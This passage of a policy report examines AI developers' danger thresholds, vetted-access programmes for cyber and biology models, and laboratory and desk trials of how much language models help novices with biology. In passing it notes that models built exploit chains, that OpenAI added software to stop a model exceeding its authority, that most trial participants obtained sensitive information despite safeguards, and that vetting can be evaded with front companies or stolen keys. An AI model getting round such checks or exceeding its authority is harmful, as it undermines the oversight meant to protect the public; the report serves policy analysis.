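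| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards |

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold and OpenAI's High threshold describe almost the same danger in biology, but the companies promise different things at the upper level. OpenAI promises to stop development until it knows what safeguards are good enough, while Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry secure models at that level against even well-resourced attackers, but it will not commit to doing so on its own, because it thinks a careful company that paused might leave the lead to less careful ones. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers cyberattacks,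 although the company restricts cyber capabilities in its products.

The baselines in these rules are also fixed in the past. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's CB-2 compares it with a world that has only the AI models of 2023. The thresholds therefore measure uplift rather than marginal risk in today's market, so a developer cannot claim that its model falls below them because a rival's is equally capable. Both companies can still take rivals into account in other ways. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as the overall risk does not increase. Anthropic may cite marginal risk to justify going ahead, but if that argument is a major part of the decision, its board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust,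 must approve.

Deciding whether a model has reached one of these thresholds takes judgment, because no single test score triggers any of them. OpenAI combines automated tests with experts' assessments. Its internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders accept or reject. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot specify in advance which tests will settle the question, so its staff must argue from the evidence they have.

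### Where recent models stand

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had crossed the Critical threshold. Among other evidence, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the first to reach this level. GPT-6 Cyber, which followed in November, has the same rating.

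OpenAI limited access to Astra's full cyber capabilities, trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, and added software that can stop it if it seems to be exceeding its authority. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with harmful cyber activity, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Critical threshold leaves much to OpenAI's judgement. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, the company paused some training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August it restarted a large training run, four days before it declared the Critical threshold crossed. This may well comply with the rule about halting development, because OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards by then. But the 2025 framework had not yet defined the standard for safeguards at the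 Critical level, so outsiders could not use it to check whether the new ones were good enough.

In biology, Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not reaching the higher CB-2 threshold. It later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse. In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

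### Acting before the evidence is complete

A developer may treat a model as having a capability without having shown that it does. Bengio and colleagues describe how this practice began in 2025. OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biology to GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence that either model could give a novice the relevant help. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections for a similar reason. Its tests had not shown that the model crossed the threshold for requiring them, but further testing might have.

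Developers have reason for caution because tests can more easily show that a model has a dangerous capability than that it lacks one. A model that fails a task might have succeeded with better instructions, more time or the right software. Researchers also cannot ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so they often use harmless tasks that require similar skills, such as growing low-risk bacteria. If developers wait for conclusive proof of danger before restricting a model, they might get it only from a real attack.

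The company's suspicion about Astra was confirmed within a month, but that is only one case, and developers can safely test cyberattacks on their own computers. Biological evidence takes longer to gather, and a precautionary limit can stay in place for years because nobody has resolved the uncertainty. Poor tests also make it easier to say that a danger "cannot be ruled out". A developer that limits a model as a precaution should therefore pay for better tests and be willing to relax the limit if they show that the model is less dangerous than it feared.

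Bengio and colleagues report that models match or exceed experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but that how much this raises the overall risk remains very uncertain. Experts disagree about whether models mainly help novices or make skilled attackers more efficient. On cyber security, they warn that overly broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive tools and weaken national security. They recommend no particular policy, but caution that governments may entrench ineffective measures by acting early or leave people exposed by waiting. Their assessment dates from February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview or OpenAI rated any model Critical in cyber security.

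### Pathogens and other controlled goods

Supporters of limits often point out that society already restricts useful things that can kill many people. In 2023, Anthropic loosely modelled the safety levels in its first Responsible Scaling Policy on the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter laboratory precautions for more dangerous organisms. A school class can grow baker's yeast on a bench, while scientists who study the Ebola virus work in sealed rooms and protective suits. Few people see this as hostility to biology, because the strictest rules apply to only a few organisms.

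The comparison with dangerous pathogens supports narrow limits on particular capabilities better than limits on whole models. Hardly anyone needs a sample of the Ebola virus, so controlling it burdens few people. A general-purpose model has a billion potential users, and a filter that is slightly too broad can inconvenience many of them. Biosafety officers also know which organisms their labs hold, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Chan and colleagues observe that developers and policymakers still have not clearly and consistently defined which AI capabilities create the greatest biological risks.

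Existing controls on biological AI are also uneven. Alongside general-purpose models, scientists use specialised tools that design proteins or predict how a virus will behave. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading tools, which found that 61.5 per cent of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Bengio and colleagues cite another survey, in which only 3 per cent of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. The weaker controls on specialised tools are partly justified, since these tools are of little use to someone who doesn't understand their output. That justification is weakening, because general-purpose models can now operate some of the tools for their users.

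Daniel Miessler wants everyone to have open models as good as the closed ones, but he also wants some friction between a harmful impulse and the act. In *Why Don't We Put Handguns in the Convenience Aisle?*, Miessler (2026) notes that handguns and fentanyl are available all over the world, yet grocery stores still don't put them within easy reach. He would likewise have popular models refuse harmful requests even though other models will help. On this view, a limit can be worthwhile even if people can get around it. The argument is convincing when applied to a bored teenager who might break into a school's network, but much less so for someone who spends months preparing a biological attack and can easily take an afternoon to find another model.

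### If the information is already public

Opponents often reply, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that the information is already online. Bengio and colleagues agree that much of it is, but point out that models help novices find and interpret it faster than they could with internet searches alone, and can supply some of the practical knowledge people normally gain in a laboratory.

A better version of the objection is that attackers lack practical skill rather than information. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI currently helps mainly with digital tasks, and that hands-on skill and laboratory work remain substantial barriers. If so, even excellent advice may not help an attacker much. This is a serious reason to doubt that today's models add much biological risk, and researchers can test it by measuring what people achieve in a real laboratory.

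This argument is much weaker in cyber security, where an attack can be entirely digital. The claim that the information is already public is wrong at the Critical level, because that threshold concerns flaws that nobody has yet reported. During one of OpenAI's tests, Astra found and used two such flaws, and OpenAI then began disclosing them to the software's maintainers.

### Companies as judges of their own models

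The companies that profit from these models also set the thresholds, run most of the tests, interpret the results and can change the rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Its later rules allow it to release even a Critical-level model if it considers the safeguards sufficient, as it did with Astra. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its framework again.

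Anthropic has changed its commitments too. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the company originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026 it has committed to delays only in particular circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors, though it says it may also pause in other cases. In May it revised the CB-2 threshold, saying the change would "better track the threat model of concern", and in June it judged Mythos 5 to be below the revised threshold. The new wording may well be better, but changing a threshold shortly before applying it to a new model invites suspicion.

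Outside checks on these decisions are limited. Anthropic leaves the final judgement to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. It must get an outside review of a risk report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. In a separate review about once a year, outside reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its judgements were correct.

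These are good reasons to distrust the companies' rules, but they do not show that the rules are too strict. A company that wants to sell its model has a motive to set a threshold too high or to decide that the model falls just short. It might also exaggerate a model's powers for publicity, as Thickstun suspected after the Hugging Face attack. But a company loses sales when it holds back a finished product, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra while it works to meet its safety standards.

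Published thresholds at least give outsiders a standard to check companies against. Anthropic (2026) keeps old versions of its policy online with a record of the changes, and has admitted to lapses such as completing a set of tests three days late. According to GovAI, the companies' frameworks also served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements.

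Both companies now argue for common standards. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers must argue that their models are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on shared limits and demonstrate adequate safeguards before building systems that exceed those limits. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, so it would address loss of control more directly than malicious users. OpenAI also cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing its own training in September, which a common standard would reduce by applying to its rivals too.

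## The case for giving vetted users more than the public

Graded access is a compromise between leaving a model unrestricted and limiting it for everyone. A developer could, for example, give a vetted penetration tester a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) that its public model refuses to write.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that a request often does not reveal its purpose. This objection is weaker if the developer also checks the user's employer, professional certificates or company registration. A request for an exploit is much more likely to be legitimate if it comes from an accredited testing firm than from an account opened yesterday.

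The benefit of vetting could be large. In the earlier example, a filter prevented 400 deaths a year and turned away a million legitimate requests. If half of those requests came from professionals who could pass a check, vetting would spare them 500,000 refusals. The added risk depends on which attackers also pass. Four people in that example could attack only with the model's help. If one of them got vetted access, the filter would prevent 300 deaths instead of 400. The honesty of the average applicant is therefore only slightly reassuring, because the attackers most likely to pass are the patient and skilled ones.

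### Defenders first

In cyber security, the policy of giving defenders better access to advanced AI than attackers is called differential access. Its supporters point out that a developer who withholds a capability from everyone does not keep it from all attackers. Some will use open-weight models slightly behind the best ones, some may steal a better model, and a state can build its own. Defenders would then face these attackers with older tools. Even the strictest regime should therefore give some defenders access.

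How many defenders get access would depend on how dangerous the capability is. Developers would actively promote low-risk capabilities, for instance by publishing the weights or paying start-ups to build on them. For medium-risk ones, they would check identities and control what each user can do. By default, they would deny access to the most dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to make a small criminal gang as capable as a state's hackers, but they would make exceptions for a few defenders.

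One proposal sorts users into three tiers. Makers of operating systems, security vendors and big software suppliers get almost full access, because they can guard the model well and one of their fixes protects millions of customers. Smaller security firms, start-ups and independent researchers can use the model to write a program that proves a flaw is real, but not to get a detailed plan for attacking a particular target. Everyone else uses the model with its normal safeguards.

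This arrangement helps organisations with good defences first. The school with one overworked technician is in the bottom tier, and it benefits only when its suppliers fix their products and the technician installs the fixes. Supporters of differential access acknowledge that tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders. They suggest a government could keep a powerful system to itself and use it to test other organisations' networks. The school would get a list of weaknesses without having a login that someone could steal, but its technician would still have to fix those weaknesses.

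### Matching access to capability

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) grade whole AI systems. They argue that access should narrow as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase, and should also depend on how safe the system has proved to be. They warn against giving unrestricted access to every advance, but also against tightly restricting low-risk systems because of worries about the most powerful ones.

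Their proposal has three tiers. Anyone could use systems for learning, even anonymously, and developers could publish the weights. Systems for exploration, meaning research and business, would require registration, with stricter checks as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use frontier systems, through a service that records who did what. Four measures determine a system's tier: its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in its field, and its declared use together with its safety record. The highest result sets the tier, so declaring that a frontier model is for homework tutoring would not lower it.

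That rule protects small models from needless restriction, but it works badly for general-purpose models. The leading models of 2026 write code, make plans and act as agents, so they would probably all fall in the frontier tier. A weaker model could be good enough for a tenant writing to a landlord, but it might not be for a patient trying to understand a rare diagnosis. Differential access can avoid this loss by varying the safeguards on a single model, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. One advantage of Toh and Jain's approach is that a weak model has no dangerous capability for a clever request to bring out.

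Toh and Jain also propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, assign the tiers. In current programmes, developers mostly do this themselves.

### The programmes in operation

Anthropic began with Project Glasswing and chose the organisations itself. On 3 December 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, called Glasswing an "initial effort" and said the company now had a better approach, its cyber verification programme, as Rediff reported. The programme had one level of access until October, when Anthropic divided it into three levels. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

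| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who can apply | Approved users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer because of high demand |
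| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An organisation that applies for an upper tier can use a lower one it qualifies for while it waits, and a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. Anthropic reviews every new application for Specialized Access, the highest tier, together with the US government. It moved the hand-picked Glasswing members into that tier without making them reapply for current models. When deciding whether to reject an organisation, Anthropic says it considers whether a government could force the organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

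In February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, which checked individuals' identities automatically and gave a few organisations more permissive models. By April it planned to admit thousands of people and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

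The scheme is now part of a larger programme called Daybreak, which has had two tiers since August. Individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which is for defensive work, but only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, which covers penetration testing and writing exploits. OpenAI requires a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber, and signing a contract does not guarantee access. Users with Blue approval get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but they need Red approval to get the same from the newer GPT-6.2 Sol.

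Google was slower to explain whom it would admit. In July, it restricted an earlier cyber model to governments and trusted partners without having published selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). Its Fairwind Program, launched in September, is for government agencies, national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and core technology platforms. Business Today's *Google introduces Fairwind programme to strengthen cyber defence* reports more than 650 partners. These partners may give the tools only to their internal security teams and must protect accounts with more than a password.

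Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google then released its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, first to a select group of defenders in the same programme. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* presents early access as a head start that lets hospitals and telephone companies improve their defences before new threats arrive. A head start loses its value once attackers have something similar, but the looser safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI give vetted users can remain useful for as long as the public version refuses the same work.

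### From application to withdrawal

An administrator usually applies for the whole organisation and describes its security work. Approval belongs to a particular account, so if a company applies from the wrong one, its security team may still get refusals. Daybreak is also off by default, which is a sensible precaution but a nuisance during an attack, because an administrator has to enable it for the right people and users of the Codex app must then switch it on.

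Next the developer checks identity. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations for a legal name, address and registration number. Someone could get past these checks with borrowed documents or a front company. To make front companies harder to use, Anthropic asks small testing firms without an industry accreditation for a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work. A criminal in a hurry would probably give up, but an intelligence service could prepare such a firm years ahead.

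Purpose is much harder to verify than identity. A passport proves who someone is, and a certificate in penetration testing proves that they know how to break into computers, but neither shows what they intend to do. Permission from the owner of the target system would be better evidence of good intent. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, but the confirmation comes from the applicant. Intentions also change. An employee who is honest when vetted may be in debt a few months later and willing to sell what the model finds.

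After approving a user, the developer loosens the safeguards by widely varying amounts. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with standard safeguards and only 2.0 per cent with Blue access, because Blue removes the separate filters but leaves the model's trained refusals in place. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers only with Red access, completed 95.0 per cent. The results show that, for this kind of work, nearly all of the protection depends on the decision to grant Red access. They do not show how many of the people who make such requests are honest.

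The remaining rules are of limited use against someone who lies. Anthropic forbids extortion, the mass destruction of data and "any request with stated malicious intent" in every tier, but most criminals will hide their intent. Looser safeguards also make accidents more likely. OpenAI acknowledges that they add risk from the model's own misbehaviour as well as from misuse, and advises customers to run the models in isolated environments without access to the open internet.

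Monitoring is supposed to catch what the application missed. Anthropic requires members to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse, but it exempts some organisations and can see much less of what their users do. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the programme to the checks that banks run on their customers. A bank works out what is normal for a customer so that unusual activity stands out. This works well when a shop assistant suddenly receives a million dollars. It works less well for penetration testers, who break into systems for a living, because an illegal break-in looks much like their legal ones.

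The person using an approved account may also not be the person who passed the check. A colleague can borrow a login, an employee can sell one, and a thief can steal an API key, the code that lets a program use the model. Suppose that 1,000 organisations have 50 approved users each and that one account in 10,000 is used by someone unapproved each year. That would be five accounts a year. Limiting access to 100 organisations would reduce this to one every two years, but the other 900 would lose the model.

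Developers try to tie access to a person or a place. OpenAI makes individual applicants register a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is present. Customers who use GPT-6 Cyber from their own programs must connect from an approved network address. Anthropic's API keys for Defense Access expire after at most seven days, and Anthropic will stop accepting API keys in that tier on 15 December. These measures are better at stopping a thief in another country than at stopping a colleague who uses an unlocked computer.

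Finally, the developer can withdraw access. Anthropic reserves the right to do so at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. But closing an account does not take back an exploit the user has already copied. Honest customers also worry about losing access, since a power company that builds its defences around a model needs to know that it will still have the model next month. Cuéllar himself said that one of the things countries want from AI is confidence that access will not be switched off.

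### Why biology is harder to grade

In cyber security, the owner of a system can make an attack on it legitimate by agreeing to it, but nobody can consent on behalf of everyone a pathogen might infect. A software exploit also loses most of its value once defenders repair the flaw it uses, while a method for making a pathogen more dangerous does not become obsolete in this way.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, offer a way to grade biological requests. Their benchmark contains 542 test questions, written by 15 specialists, in three categories:

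- "Catastrophe Avoidance" covers a minute part of biology that could contribute to mass death, such as advice on evading the checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Models should refuse these questions from general users, and developers should leave the material out of the training data. Biosecurity experts could get access after further vetting, to test what a model still knows.
- "Biomedical DURC" (dual-use research of concern) covers methods that legitimate scientists use but that have notable potential for misuse. Models should answer verified researchers and refuse everyone else.
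- "Related Biology" covers harmless subjects, including general questions about dangerous ones. Models should always answer.

The top category is fairly easy to administer because hardly anyone needs it. Most of the difficulty is in the middle category, which includes general techniques for working with viruses. Vaccine researchers, their students and their technicians all need these techniques, so covering everyone with a good reason would mean vetting a great many people. Marshall and colleagues describe the boundary between acceptable and dangerous knowledge as a gradient, so two careful reviewers could put the same question in different categories.

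A biologist also has no equivalent of the system owner's permission, so a developer has to rely heavily on the biologist's institution. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites applications from organisations whose research fits their mission. It asks them to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insiders and a named person who oversees access. They must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. This leaves much of the monitoring to people who can see the laboratory, which is sensible because OpenAI cannot. But the protection is only as good as the least careful approved institution, and Chan and colleagues' warning about insiders applies to all of them.

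OpenAI keeps its most capable biology models in a separate programme, GPT-Rosalind. At the launch in April, only American businesses could apply. They had to be doing research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit access to approved users in secure environments, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers: Discovery, for everyday work such as reading papers and analysing data, and Research, for work at the frontier of biology. Laboratories at American universities can apply through their lead scientist, but each laboratory needs its own approval.

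Anthropic's cyber programme keeps the biology safeguards in place in every tier, including Specialized Access. That separation makes sense, because skill at testing computer security is no reason to trust someone with help on dangerous pathogens.

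## How much AI models help a would-be biological attacker

Limiting a model's help with biology protects people only if the model would otherwise let an attacker do something they could not do with the internet alone. Since researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, some test what people can produce at a desk, such as a written plan or the answer to a hard virology question. Others have people attempt harmless procedures in a laboratory. AI models now produce large gains on the desk tests, but produced a modest gain at most in the one large laboratory trial.

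The first desk studies found little evidence that AI models help. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, an American research institute, had people plan a biological attack with or without a language model and found no significant difference in the quality of the plans. The same year, OpenAI gave threat-planning tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies used models that are now far out of date.

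Models then improved quickly on written tests. Anthropic reports that within a year Claude went from below expert level to comfortably above it on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. The experts it was compared with had answered only questions in their own speciality. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, models have rapidly approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests in this area. A test that every new model passes cannot show which models are dangerous. It also cannot show whether an untrained person could use the answers in a laboratory, so researchers needed trials with people.

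### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude.) Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet, including YouTube and scientific papers, but no AI. The other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which ran without their safety filters.

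Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and had to work out their own methods and materials. Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Together, these tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

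Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks, or 5.2 per cent. Five of the 76 without models did so, or 6.6 per cent. Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial, gives these success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet and AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
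| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The clearest difference was in keeping cells alive. If models made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time, which narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 per cent succeeded with models and 62.5 per cent without, a statistically significant difference. That result still calls for some caution, because Hong and colleagues compared several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, and people who keep attending may differ from those who drop out. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

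Models also seem to have helped people get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. The exception was the last step of assembling DNA. In that task, people who used models requested materials sooner than the others but took about as long to request the right ones, because the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials.

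### What a null result can rule out

So few people finished the core tasks that the difference between 5.2 and 6.6 per cent is weak evidence in either direction. If two more people in the model group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8 per cent and the models would have appeared to help. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, is therefore wide. It runs from about a quarter of the success rate without models to 2.6 times that rate.

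Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90 per cent power, assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group would complete the core tasks. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and only 6.6 per cent of the internet group completed them. With a baseline that low, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12 per cent. It had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17 per cent.

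The trial is much better at ruling out very large effects. If models had raised the success rate to the 40 per cent in the plan, about 31 people in the model group would have finished instead of four. We can reasonably conclude that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, which surprised many experts, but the trial does not show that they added nothing.

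Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis. They estimate that access to AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate is 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. On these estimates, the probability that models help at all is about 86 per cent for a typical task and 78 per cent for the core sequence. They added this analysis after the planned ones had proved underpowered, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, though other versions of it produced broadly similar results.

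The earlier example of 100 malicious users assumed that a model raised the number capable of mass harm from one to five. These figures make a fivefold increase look unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models. But a real attack would have more steps than the trial, and small gains can multiply. If a model made each of five independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, success of the whole project would be 5.4 times as likely. The steps are not independent, though, because a person who is good at one tends to be good at the next. The estimate for the three core tasks together was also no higher than for a single one.

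Smaller trials can rule out even less. In the pilot reported in Romero-Severson and colleagues' *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), ten untrained people at Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. OpenAI supplied the models. The people who used them did somewhat better than those with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few participants, even a large difference could be luck. If four out of five people succeeded with a model and one out of five without, chance alone would produce a gap that large in the model's favour about one time in ten. A pilot of this size is useful mainly for learning how to run a bigger trial.

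### Large gains at the computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect. ("In silico" means on a computer.) They tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of problems, mostly written questions with a few programming and design tasks. Ten participants from subjects such as English and film answered the written questions, alternating between working with models and without. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. Most did one long task each, either with models or without. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half to 13 hours.

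Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, a big improvement, by a factor of roughly three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. It compares the two groups' odds of a right answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 per cent with models and 5.1 per cent without, while experts with only the internet scored 22.2 per cent. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the three other tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The comparison somewhat favours the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes for each virology question and the experts had 15 to 30.

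Models often did better alone than with a novice. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research questions, models alone scored 60.5 per cent, while novices using them scored 42.2 per cent. The novices were also overconfident. When people with models reported complete confidence in an answer, they averaged only about 45 per cent, although people without models averaged even less, about 35 per cent. In a laboratory, an attacker with that kind of confidence could spend weeks on a method that was never going to work.

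In one long virology exercise, novices scored 53.4 per cent with AI models and 58.2 per cent without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key scientific paper, so there was less for a model to add, and had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

The study also reports that 89.6 per cent of participants with models had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. This figure comes from AI software that read participants' written notes, not from a survey question, and is the share whose notes showed no sign of such difficulty. Someone who met a refusal and switched to another model might not have mentioned it. The software may also have been unreliable, since it found signs of model refusals in the notes of 22 per cent of participants who had no model to refuse them, close to the 25 per cent among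 those who were using models. The finding still suggests that the safeguards of mid-2025 rarely stopped novices from getting help with hard biology questions. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened if someone had openly asked for help with a weapon.

### Why the results differ

Both trials used models from mid-2025 and people with little experience of biology, so most of the difference must come from what the researchers measured. A model can supply the whole written answer to a question about a failed experiment, but to keep cells alive, a person also has to notice when a dish looks wrong and handle it without contaminating it. Scientists largely learn these skills by watching someone else. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

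Yet hands-on skill cannot fully explain the results. Among the core tasks, the evidence of a benefit is strongest for keeping cells alive, which depends heavily on that skill. The model group did worse only at assembling DNA, which involves a good deal of on-screen analysis, and there the models' mistakes got in the way. Model errors are a less durable barrier than the need for manual skill, because developers can fix the errors in the next version.

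Novices also used the models badly. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a model can comment on a photograph of an experiment. People who used the models more did not do significantly better at keeping cells alive. A beginner who gets a wrong answer may not recognise it or know what to ask next. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped. Zhang and colleagues' novices had similar trouble, which is why the models often did better alone than with a novice using them. But on a written test, a novice can get the mark by copying an answer without understanding it.

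The difference in statistical power also matters. Zhang and colleagues could compare several hundred completed tasks, whereas Hong and colleagues' main result depends on the nine people who finished. But the same ten people did most of the tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study, so the larger number is less reassuring than it sounds.

Neither trial covers everything an attacker would have to do. Zhang and colleagues left out laboratory work. Hong and colleagues provided a laboratory, so their participants did not have to buy equipment, get past a supplier's checks or avoid notice. They also tested the tasks separately and simplified some of them. Active Site notes that the virus they chose is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. The trial was easier than an attack in these ways but harder in others, because an attacker could take much longer than 156 hours, study at home, recruit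 someone with training or wait for a better model. Chan and colleagues call the laboratory evidence mixed and add that software for planning and using other tools can make an AI system more capable than the model alone.

### Trained biologists

Trained people may be more worrying than novices, because they can judge a model's advice better and already have the manual skill that most of Hong and colleagues' participants lacked. No published trial appears to have measured how much models help trained people in a laboratory, so the evidence about them comes from desk-based studies, mostly by developers.

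Anthropic's early trials were small, with novice participants. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, trials of this kind showed a notable gain and contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. As of July 2025, the institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek.

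Anthropic ran two trials of Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had doctorates but no weapons expertise, and reported them in the model's system card, a document on its abilities and risks. In the first trial, participants wrote a protocol, a set of laboratory instructions, for a virology task. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures for people who used Mythos Preview, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Secondary accounts put the average score at 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone. Nobody produced a complete protocol, but the model helped these biologists considerably if those figures are right. Small differences between models probably mean little here, since Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5.

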